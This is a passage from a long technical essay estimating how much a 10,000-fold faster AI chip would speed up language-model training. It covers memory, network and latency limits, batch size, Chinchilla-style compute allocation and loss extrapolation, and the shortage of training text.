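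Each stage is a grid of 70 by 70 cells that needs about 250 rounds of updates, and updating one cell takes about 2 femtojoules (2e-15 joules). From this, the team estimated that eight stages use about 20 billionths of a joule per image. For the GPU, they counted the FLOP that conventional generators need and divided by the manufacturer's figure for FLOP per joule. The GPU uses more energy than this in practice, so the comparison favors the GPU.

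The result is an energy saving. It doesn't measure speed, although the paper's timings imply that one image would take roughly 0.4 milliseconds. It also doesn't cover training or models that write text. A developer could use a similar saving in training to speed up a run by powering 10,000 times as many chips with the same electricity, but would have to buy the chips and connect them all.

The saving also shrank on a harder task. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the team had to add a conventional neural network to translate between the pictures and the chip. This network was about a tenth of the size of a purely conventional generator of equal quality, so the total saving was only about tenfold. Amdahl's law predicts this, since a tenth of the original work stayed on ordinary hardware.

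Jelinčič and colleagues call the hybrid a first attempt and expect better ones. Simulation limited them to about 50,000 cells, and they expect early chips to hold many more and to run 100 to 1,000 times faster than the simulations. They write that it would be naive to expect a layout that suits the hardware to be enough, alone, to model arbitrarily complex data. In their tests, adding cells without adding connections sometimes made the images worse.

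Stephen Whitelam, a physicist who designs thermodynamic computers, says in Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* that the designs so far are only as capable as the small neural networks of around 1990. Normal Computing, a competitor of Extropic, argues in *AI inference needs new hardware* that customers want to run the models they already have, while hardware like Extropic's requires them to train new ones. Normal Computing has its own chips to sell, but its objection is serious for anyone hoping to speed up the training of existing language models.

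The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* also mentions optical chips, which use light to accelerate neural networks. Their headline figures also need to be adjusted for the parts of training they don't speed up. If multiplication took 95% of a training step and light reduced that to nothing, the remaining 5%, including any time spent converting signals between light and electronics, would limit the speed-up of the whole step to 20-fold.

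### Keeping the chips supplied with data

A chip that speeds up every calculation in training still needs data to work on. An H100 can perform about 600 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. It stays busy only because it uses each number many times after fetching it.

For example, doubling the side of two square grids of numbers (matrices) means that multiplying them takes eight times the arithmetic but only four times the memory traffic. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, arithmetic and memory traffic take equally long on an H100 when the side is about 900. At a side of 10,000, roughly the width of a large language model's layers, the arithmetic takes 11 times as long as the traffic. If the arithmetic became 10,000 times faster and the memory stayed the same, this multiplication would run only 11 times faster.

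Communication between chips causes a similar problem. A developer can divide a training run by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text, by splitting individual matrices across chips, or by placing different layers on different chips. Large runs combine these methods, all of which require chips to exchange results. As a developer adds chips, each one gets a smaller piece of work, so it does less arithmetic for every byte it sends or receives.

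Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches through ways of dividing a training run and picks the fastest. They used it to find how large a three-month run could get before each chip fell below 80% of the efficiency it could sustain alone. For a conventional model, the limit was about 2e28 FLOP on H100s and 3e28 on the older, slower A100s. The H100 servers had 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of the A100 servers but only about twice the memory and network speed, so data movement began to hold them back at a slightly smaller scale. The difference is within the method's error, but it illustrates how a faster chip can fail to raise the limit.

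Faster networks and shorter delays raise the limit most when combined. Making the network between servers as fast as the links inside them raised the limit from 2e28 to 4e29 FLOP. Cutting delays to a tenth on the old network raised it to 1e29. Making both improvements raised it to 5e31.

The running example assumes that memory and communication also become 10,000 times faster, so it avoids shortages of bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection carries per second. But better electronics could not reduce latency by the same factor. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for the unavoidable delay in one matrix multiplication, including communication. Dividing that by 10,000 leaves 0.9 nanoseconds, in which light travels 27 centimetres, and a data centre with 100,000 chips is far larger than that.

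### Layers, batches and the critical batch size

Microsecond delays hardly matter today because one matrix multiplication in a large training run typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. At 10,000 times the speed, a 1-millisecond multiplication would take 0.1 microseconds, and the 9-microsecond delay would last 90 times as long as the multiplication.

More chips can't remove these delays, because training has to do some things in order. Each layer of a model needs the output of the layer before it. Each batch of text needs the parameters as the previous batch left them. The shortest possible run is therefore

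minimum time = (training tokens / tokens per batch) × layers × delay per layer

Chip speed doesn't appear in this formula. A developer who wants a shorter run needs larger batches, fewer layers or shorter delays.

Larger batches let more chips work at once, since each chip can process a different part of the batch, but they help only up to a point. A small batch gives a rough estimate of how the parameters should change. More text makes the estimate more accurate, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra text improves it little.

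Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula proposed in 2018, in which the improvement from one step is the largest possible improvement divided by (1 + critical size/batch size). With a batch of the critical size, a step achieves half of the maximum. With a batch ten times larger, it achieves 91%, so ten times the arithmetic yields only 1.8 times the improvement per step.

Better models can use larger batches, because it takes more text to find a further improvement in a model that already predicts well. From this, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer that the critical batch size grows with about the sixth root of training compute. If compute rose 10,000-fold, matching data would grow 100-fold and batches could become 4.6 times larger, so training would take about 22 times as many steps. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found faster growth, close to the cube root of compute, which would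 allow batches 21 times larger and require only about five times as many steps. However, many of DeepSeek's models were trained on more than their matching data, so the result may not carry over.

### The latency limit

Epoch AI used this reasoning to calculate a maximum size for a training run, as did Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. Their worked examples use rather different inputs.

| | Epoch AI | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph |
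|---|---|---|
| Delay per matrix multiplication | 13.7 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| Multiplications in sequence per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Delay per layer | 110 to 120 microseconds | 36 microseconds |
| Tokens per batch | 60 million | 4 million |
| Length of run | Nine months | Three months |
| Largest possible run | 6e31 FLOP | 2e31 FLOP |

Epoch AI's figure of 13.7 microseconds per multiplication consists of 4.5 microseconds to start the multiplication on the chip and 9.2 to combine results among the eight GPUs in a server. Each layer has four multiplications in sequence, and training passes through it once forwards and once backwards, for a total of eight. On these figures, a developer could train a model of at most 700 trillion parameters in nine months, using a matching amount of data.

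That example leaves out delays between servers. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimated a delay of about 400 microseconds per layer, which reduced the maximum to 7e30 FLOP. After allowing for growth in batch size and for uncertainty, it arrived at the range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

The two analyses agree reasonably well, but they aren't independent. Epoch AI used Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's theory of how batches can grow and took the 4.5 microseconds from their measurements on an A100. Both analyses describe 2024 hardware, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

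### Where the running example falls

The latency limit affects a developer who wants the same model sooner much more than one who wants a larger model. With data matched to model size, a run of 5e26 FLOP trains about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. With 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's delays, the run needs about 10 million steps of at least 3.6 milliseconds each, or about 10 hours in total. The 100-day run could therefore become at most 235 times faster, and could not finish in the 14 minutes that the hardware speed-up alone would imply. With Epoch AI's larger batches and longer delays, the minimum would be about 2.3 hours, a speed-up of about 1,060 times.

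The 5e30 FLOP run trains on 100 times as many tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect batch size and the number of layers to grow at nearly the same rate, so their effects roughly cancel. The minimum time therefore rises 100-fold to about 42 days, which is still within 100 days. Delays slow the larger model's training less because its multiplications are much bigger, so the chips have more to do between delays.

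Reaching that minimum would require leaving the chips idle much of the time. For runs that keep them busy, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency limit is nine times lower, at about 3e30 FLOP for three months. The running example is a little above this limit but well below their absolute limit of 2e31 FLOP. At full efficiency, the example run would take about 127 days instead of 100, a delivered speed-up of about 7,800.

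The running example has less room within Epoch AI's range than it first appears, because the worked examples behind that range assume nine-month runs. A 100-day run could reach only about a fifth to a seventh as much compute, which would lower the maximum of 6e31 FLOP to about 1e31 and the maximum of 7e30 to about 1e30. The running example's compute lies between these two lower limits. The limit that applies to it is probably nearer the higher one, because 100,000 very fast chips need to exchange results among fewer servers than 300 million ordinary ones.

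Developers could reduce delays somewhat. Epoch AI suggests connecting all servers directly to one another, putting more GPUs in each server, and improving the communication software. It cites Meta's modified version of Nvidia's software, which Meta says saves tens of microseconds. Models might also work with fewer layers. Researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from some trained models with little loss of quality, though nobody knows whether developers could train models without those layers from the start.

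Batch size probably matters most. The latency limit rises with the square of the batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph complain that the subject has received very little research for its importance. If batches could grow as quickly as DeepSeek's results suggest, which they consider rather optimistic, the point at which H100s lose efficiency would move from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP, far above the running example. If the largest useful batch were only a third of what they assume, 5e30 FLOP would take at least about 127 days even with the chips mostly idle, so the larger model would no longer fit into a 100-day run.

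## From training speed to model size and loss

A developer with 10,000 times the compute can't sensibly train a model 10,000 times larger, because some of the extra compute is needed to train on more tokens. Researchers have measured how best to divide compute between parameters and tokens, and have fitted formulas that predict the resulting loss. These formulas can turn a speed-up into a predicted loss to three decimal places, but the prediction is less certain than that precision suggests.

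### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

The most direct way to find the best division of compute between model size and training text is to fix the compute and vary the model size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the *Chinchilla* paper, does this for nine budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP, with models of many sizes at each. At a given budget, a very small model trains on a lot of text but has too few parameters to make good use of it, while a very large one trains on too little text. Loss plotted against model size therefore forms a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best size for that budget.

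The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51. A separate method, which took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, gave 0.50 for both. The team also repeated the valley method on other data, and the power for model size was 0.50 on a collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code. A power of 0.5 is a square root, so making the best use of 10,000 times the compute calls for about 100 times the parameters and 100 times the tokens.

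At fixed compute, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. If the extra parameters reduce the loss by more than the missing tokens raise it, the model was too small. The best split is where the two effects cancel. Parameters and tokens reduce the loss at fairly similar rates, so they have to grow together to keep the effects balanced, which is why the split is even.

Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer in 2020. They found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of training tokens only as compute to the power 0.27, so most of any new compute should go into a larger model. The *Chinchilla* team attributed much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the parameter adjustments and reduces it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule and number of tokens for every model, and judged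 shorter training by the loss partway through a run, before the final small adjustments. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have been with a schedule matched to their length.

Kaplan's models were also mostly smaller, and his team's method of counting parameters matters more at small sizes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which including the vocabulary parameters raised the exponent linking loss to model size from 0.135 to 0.366.

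*Chinchilla* tested the two rules against each other at 1e21 FLOP. Kaplan's rule gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and *Chinchilla*'s gives 2.86 billion. Of two models trained at close to these sizes, the smaller finished with the lower loss.

The table applies both rules to four increases in compute.

| Increase in compute | Parameters and tokens, *Chinchilla* (each) | Parameters, Kaplan | Tokens, Kaplan |
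|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 32× | 155× | 6.5× |
| 10,000-fold | 100× | 830× | 12× |
| 30,000-fold | 173× | 1,850× | 16× |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000× | 24,000× | 42× |

Training models "thousands of times larger" on proportionally more data therefore requires a speed-up in the millions. A model 1,000 times larger needs a million times the compute, and one 3,000 times larger needs nine million times. The promise of such models was easier to defend before 2022, when Kaplan's rule was the best available and a 30,000-fold speed-up seemed enough for a model 1,850 times larger.

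Because model size grows with the square root of training speed, an error in the estimated speed-up also causes a proportionally smaller error in model size. If a 10,000-fold faster chip makes training only 500 times faster, the model can still be 22 times larger. The 7,800-fold speed-up from the latency calculation allows a model 88 times larger, close to the 100 times that a full 10,000-fold speed-up would allow.

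### Why compute doesn't grow in line with model size

Forecasters can mistake a chart of performance against model size for a chart of performance against compute. The mistake is easy to make with GPT-3 because OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, all on 300 billion tokens, so compute rises in proportion to size within that family. Extending the trend to a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 suggests a training run of about 3e26 FLOP, less than Grok 4's.

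That model would have 175 trillion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 3,500 trillion tokens, and training would take 3.7e30 FLOP, about 12,000 times as much as training on 300 billion tokens.

A larger model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would still do better than GPT-3, but a developer with that much compute could do far better with a smaller model and more text. Another reason the trend within the GPT-3 family is misleading is that its smallest models were trained on much more text than was best for their compute. They therefore performed worse than that compute allowed, and a line drawn from them to the largest model exaggerates what extra compute can achieve.

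The square-root rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. But a smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects heavy use may train one on more data than the rule gives for its size and accept a slightly higher loss. In the running example, that choice would make the model less than 100 times larger and would require even more text.

### The loss formula

To predict the loss itself, the *Chinchilla* team fitted a formula with five constants to the results of their training runs:

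L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor. A/N^α is the error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the error from training on a limited amount of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². For the baseline of 5e26 FLOP, N is about 2.04 trillion parameters and D is about 40.8 trillion tokens. The parameter term of the loss, 406.4/N^0.34, is then 0.027, and the data term, 410.7/D^0.28, is 0.063. Together they give a reducible loss of 0.090, and adding the irreducible loss of 1.69 gives a total of 1.780.

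With 10,000 times the compute, the model has about 204 trillion parameters and trains on about 4,080 trillion tokens. The hundredfold increase in N divides the parameter term by 100^0.34, or 4.8, and the same increase in D divides the data term by 100^0.28, or 3.6. The terms shrink to 0.006 and 0.017, so the reducible loss is 0.023 and the total loss is 1.713.

The total loss falls by less than 4%, while the reducible loss falls by 74%. The geometric mean of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 16.9% to 18.0%. If the run were only 500 times faster, the reducible loss would still fall to 0.036, so more than four fifths of the predicted improvement would remain.

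### The same calculation with corrected constants

These results depend on constants that turned out to be partly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data behind the fit from a chart in the original paper. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. They refitted the formula to 240 runs, leaving out five outliers whose models were trained on very little text for their size.

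The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and they fit the recovered data much better. Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons why the original constants fit worse. First, the published constants were rounded too heavily. Comments left in the original paper's source file give β as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the original fitting software stopped before it found the best constants, as the *Chinchilla* team confirmed.

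Early stopping also explains why the team reported such a narrow uncertainty interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that sets model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team probably had fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later checked the interval with a separate reading of the chart and found one more than forty times wider.

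The table repeats the running example with each set of constants, always at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Constants | Loss before | Loss after | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.780 | 1.713 | 0.090 | 0.023 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.775 | 1.714 | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.864 | 1.826 | 0.047 | 0.009 |

The refitted formula gives the larger model a loss of 1.826, which is worse than the 1.780 that the published formula gives the smaller one. Most of this difference comes from E. The standard error of the refitted E is 0.03, nearly as large as the predicted improvement of 0.038. The two fits are closer on the proportional reduction in reducible loss, which is 74% with the rounded constants and 81% with the refitted ones. We can therefore be more confident that most of the reducible loss would disappear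 than we can be about the final loss.

The refit also brings the best ratio to about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the team's other two methods and the ratio it used to train *Chinchilla*. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at *Chinchilla*'s scale, and the gap widens at larger scales. For a run of 5.65e26 FLOP, close to the baseline, they give 1 trillion parameters and 94 trillion tokens.

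All three rows take the formula far beyond the experiments it came from. The models in those experiments had at most about 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The baseline model has about 125 times the maximum parameter count and uses 80 times the maximum number of tokens. For the larger model, the factors are about 12,500 and 8,000. The *Chinchilla* paper's own table of projections stops at 10 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the larger model's size.

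### How well long extrapolations have worked

The best-known success is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report describes predicting the model's final loss from runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. The formula had three constants, one for the irreducible loss and two in a term that shrank as compute grew. The prediction was very close to the actual loss, which OpenAI measured on internal code that was not in the training data.

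That prediction covered the same factor of 10,000 in compute as the running example, but it ended at GPT-4's training compute, well below where the example starts. OpenAI also published too little about the smaller runs for outsiders to reproduce the prediction.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, ran a more recent test with a series of models called Delphi. It published its forecast of the largest run's loss before that run had finished. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the run used 1e23 FLOP to train a 25-billion-parameter model on about 628 billion tokens. The forecast relied on runs with at least 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

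The formula alone doesn't explain this success. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the seven largest Delphi runs from 81 smaller ones. Marin's forecast missed by 0.018 on average, but an ordinary fit of the *Chinchilla* formula missed by 0.149, more than twice the improvement of 0.067 predicted for the running example. The most accurate method started with the formula and corrected it with a machine-learning model. Its errors were 0.005 at 1e21 FLOP, 0.006 at 1e22 and 0.032 at 1e23, so even the best method was less reliable at the largest scale.

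A formula's good fit to existing training runs is weak evidence that it will predict much larger ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the *Chinchilla* formula to four published sets of runs in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute predicted for a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. The search may have missed the most extreme curves, so the true gap could be larger.

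Such different curves can fit equally well because the constants compensate for one another. Over a limited range, a high irreducible loss with a steep decline towards it can look almost the same as a low irreducible loss with a gentler decline. The curves separate only at larger scales. More careful fitting helps but doesn't remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two nearly optimal fits that still differed 75-fold in the compute needed. The running example extends its curve much further than 300-fold.

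The division of compute between parameters and tokens is more certain. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the model sizes in the *Chinchilla* paper differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by its descriptions of the models. They repeated the fit with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The ratio fell by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute. If that decline continued across the running example's four orders of magnitude, the ratio would fall by 2 to 5, which would hardly change the projected model.

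They also distorted the model sizes deliberately. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but kept it constant across scales. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model, or subtracting one, did more harm. It made the best ratio rise or fall with compute, because the error is large for a small model and trivial for a large one. The estimate of E also varied from 1.565 to 1.897, a range several times wider than the reducible loss of the baseline run. The study supports the rule of 20 tokens per parameter over the range of the original experiments but doesn't test whether the loss keeps falling beyond that range.

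### What could bend the curve

Even if the formula is exactly right, the total loss levels off as it approaches E. It is unknown whether the reducible part of the loss keeps shrinking at the same rate.

There are already signs that it may not follow a simple power law. The *Chinchilla* team found a slight curve in its own results, with lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest runs having different slopes. The team left this curve out of its formula but noted that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than predicted, and so need even more text. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested for curvature by fitting formulas to the *Chinchilla* runs with up to 4 billion parameters and using them to predict the 24 larger runs. A standard power law missed by 1.34% on average, and a formula that allowed for curvature missed by 0.79%. On a loss of 1.78, an error of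 1.34% amounts to 0.024, which is more than a third of the improvement in the running example.

A more obvious problem is that the formula doesn't cover a developer who runs out of new text and has to repeat it. In the experiments behind the formula, models were trained on less than one full pass through their text, so every token was new. The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on the quality of the text. DeepSeek's researchers found that it is lower for better text, and a developer who needs 100 times as many tokens may have to use worse text.

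Training settings can also make the loss higher or lower than the fitted curve predicts. The *Chinchilla* paper found that planning the learning-rate schedule for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one clearly raised the loss. If only the largest run has this problem, its loss will be higher than predicted. If the small runs have it instead, the fitted curve will be too steep or too shallow, as seems to have happened to Kaplan's team. Marin's recipe for Delphi includes a rule that adjusts the learning rate as the number of tokens grows. Nobody has tested such rules on a run of 5e30 FLOP, where batches would also be far larger than today's.

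The exponents describe one way of training models, and better methods could make loss fall faster as parameters and tokens increase. The *Chinchilla* team pointed out that theory suggests an exponent of 0.5 for the parameter term in some very simple networks, compared with their fitted 0.34, and encouraged researchers to look for methods with higher exponents. If both exponents were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in both parameters and tokens would cut the reducible loss to a tenth rather than a quarter. The running example excludes this possibility because it holds algorithms fixed.

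### Are the returns too small to matter?

If the curve holds, a 10,000-fold increase in compute lowers the loss only from 1.78 to 1.71. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss from 6 to 3 on the compute chart published by Kaplan's team took a million times the compute. More generally, if accuracy means the inverse of the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew anywhere near that fast.

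Ord adds that better algorithms don't change this relationship. They divide the compute needed for every level of accuracy by the same factor, perhaps three a year by the estimate he uses, so the ratio between one level and the next stays the same. On his reading, scaling laws are impressively smooth and long-lasting, and they reliably predict poor returns.

His arithmetic is right, but the 20th power depends on counting the whole loss, including the part no model can remove. With the published *Chinchilla* constants, the baseline model's loss of 1.78 could never be halved, because it can't fall below 1.69. The reducible loss is a fairer measure of progress, and in the running example it halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. That is still a large increase, but far smaller than the million-fold increase per halving that the 20th power implies.

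Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, do separate the reducible loss, and they still find strongly diminishing returns. They use a simpler formula based on compute alone:

L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

By this formula, raising training compute from 1e20 to 1e24 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.65. The same 10,000-fold increase from the baseline of 5e26 FLOP lowers it by only 0.06, about a tenth as much.

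Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers will gradually lose their lead. They compare a developer with a constant budget of $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, while better chips and algorithms help both. By their formula, the richer developer's lead in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. The same argument implies that a developer with exclusive access to faster chips would have a smaller advantage than one would expect from a 10,000-fold speed-up.

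Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models at a given running cost have been catching up with the overall leaders, but the gap for models of a given size has stayed constant or grown, and the researchers call the data inconclusive. They limit the argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether it applies when models learn from their own output or by trial and error.

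The main reply to both arguments is that small falls in loss have gone with large gains in ability. For example, *Gopher* and *Chinchilla* were trained with roughly the same compute. According to the published formula, *Chinchilla*'s loss should be 0.057 lower than *Gopher*'s, slightly less than the 0.067 reduction predicted for the running example. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, *Chinchilla* answered 67.6% correctly and *Gopher* 60.0%. On a difficult reading test for school pupils, the scores were 82.3% and 71.6%. The models also differed in a few details of training, so the lower loss may not account for the whole gain.

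Scores on a particular test can also rise suddenly while the loss declines smoothly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Delphi models solved almost none of a set of school mathematics problems until training compute reached 1e22 FLOP. The model trained with 1e23 FLOP solved 25.9%.

A small difference in average loss can also hide large differences on the tokens that matter. Most tokens in ordinary text are either easy to guess or impossible to predict with confidence, so a better model gains little on them. A model that follows an argument more reliably may do much better on tokens that depend on the argument, such as the answer at the end of a calculation, but there are too few of these to change the average much.

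Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the average amount of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. For a loss difference of 0.067, the observer would need about 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words. With the refitted constants, the difference is 0.038 and the observer would need about 70 tokens. They use the formula to show that models become harder to tell apart as their losses converge, but both of these differences could be detected within a paragraph, so they are not negligible.

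The next fall of 0.067 may be worth more or less than earlier ones. *Chinchilla* improved on a model that still made many elementary mistakes, and the same gain in prediction may bring less once those are gone, or more if what remains to be learned is mostly difficult reasoning. Ord allows that the practical and financial value of AI may rise much faster than its measured accuracy, in which case a very expensive improvement could still pay for itself.

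## Finding enough data to match

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with compute C needs √(20C/6) tokens, which is about 4,080 trillion for the larger model in the running example. The predicted loss of 1.713 depends on the developer finding all of these tokens, each new to the model and about as useful as the text in the *Chinchilla* experiments. In 2024, the largest training datasets that Epoch AI knew of held about 15 trillion tokens.

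### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public text from the number of web pages. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. Pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, held an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, the indexed pages would hold about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

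Much of this text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers can use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. But developers can also train a model on good text more than once, which Villalobos and colleagues treated as making the stock three to five times larger. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The running example needs nearly 14 times the central estimate and four times the upper limit.

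By one estimate, public text would run out at a matched training run of about 5e28 FLOP, or 100 times the baseline. That would cover only the first two of the running example's four orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's wider estimate, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens by 2030, also counts images, video and audio. The internet holds perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI valued each image or second at 22 tokens, so together they add roughly as much as the text does. Audio adds 50 to 100 trillion tokens. The value of 22 is a guess about future methods, since one existing model uses 1,024 tokens per image and the most compact encodings use about 32. (The summary of Epoch AI's study gives the size of the indexed web as 500 trillion words, but the calculation uses 500 trillion tokens, which is about 400 trillion words.)

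The upper end of that range depends on several generous assumptions. In Epoch AI's illustration, the internet holds 6 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video, and this stock doubles by 2030. Developers discard 80% of it and train on the rest ten times. That leaves 2.4 quadrillion distinct tokens, so the running example would still have to repeat some of its data. If the speed-up came overnight, the stock would not yet have doubled. Epoch AI also found too little research to say how much images and sound improve a model's handling of language.

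The later essay *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, repeats the estimate of 300 trillion tokens. The estimate's age probably matters little, because Villalobos and colleagues expected the web's text to grow by no more than 10% a year. At that rate, the stock would take 27 years to grow 14-fold.

Private text would help, but it is hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using this text would violate people's privacy, much of it is poorly written, and rival companies control different parts of it. Paying people to write more would be too slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At that rate, they would need 47 years to write enough for the running example.

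### If only the hardware improves

If the developer finds no new text and spends the whole 10,000-fold gain on model size, the model has about 20 quadrillion parameters and trains on the baseline's 41 trillion tokens. In the published loss formula, the parameter term falls from 0.027 to 0.001, but the data term stays at 0.063. The reducible loss therefore falls from 0.090 to 0.065, a reduction of 28%, compared with 74% if the data grew to match the model. Even an infinitely large model would reduce this loss by less than 30%.

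The table adds an intermediate case, in which the developer uses the whole effective stock of public text. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from the published constants and the second from those refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column gives the speed-up that would reach the same loss if matching data were available.

| Data available | Tokens | Parameters | Reducible loss removed | Equivalent speed-up with matching data |
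|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching data | 4,080 trillion | 204 trillion | 74% / 81% | 10,000 |
| All public text | 300 trillion | 2,800 trillion | 57% / 73% | 300 / 1,600 |
| Baseline's text only | 41 trillion | 20,400 trillion | 28% / 51% | 9 / 57 |

The choice of constants matters much more here than it did with matching data. Under the refitted constants, more than half of the baseline's reducible loss comes from the model's limited size, so a larger model can remove more of it than under the published constants, where most of the loss comes from the limited text. With either set, a developer who has no new text and uses a 10,000-fold speed-up only to train a larger model wastes nearly all of it.

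These figures are also seriously limited because the *Chinchilla* formula doesn't account for overfitting, in which a model memorises peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In the formula, adding parameters always lowers the loss. The model in the last row has 500 parameters for every token, 10,000 times the matching ratio, and overfitting can begin at far lower ratios. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that with ordinary training settings and 200 million tokens of text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

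The formula may also understate how much more text would help a very large model. It predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with five model sizes and four amounts of text, and found that the benefit of more text grew with model size.

### Repeating the text

The calculation above assumes the model reads its text only once. Each full pass through the text is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much extra epochs help, using more than 400 trained models. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further epochs kept helping until about the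 sixteenth, after which the gains faded quickly.

A difference of 0.5% matters for this projection, though it would be small for most purposes. Using 10,000 times the compute is expected to reduce the loss by less than 4%, so a 0.5% penalty would cancel about an eighth of the improvement.

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the value of repeated text. If a model reads U distinct tokens once and then repeats them R times, they are worth

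U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

new tokens. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16. The running example's model could read 255 trillion distinct tokens 16 times, but by this formula they would be worth only 2,670 trillion new ones. Even 255 trillion may be hard to find, because 10% to 40% of the indexed web is only 51 to 204 trillion tokens.

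A developer with no new text can still benefit from repeating the text it has. Sixteen epochs on the baseline's 41 trillion tokens would be worth about as much as one pass over 430 trillion different tokens, and the published loss formula would then predict a 60% reduction in reducible loss instead of 28%. This is optimistic because Muennighoff's formula also leaves out overfitting. His team saw the loss rise again in some runs but expected better training settings to prevent this.

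Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from repeating data in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and compared each model's loss with what the *Chinchilla* formula predicts if every token had been new. The gap grew faster than the number of repetitions, and faster for larger models and smaller datasets.

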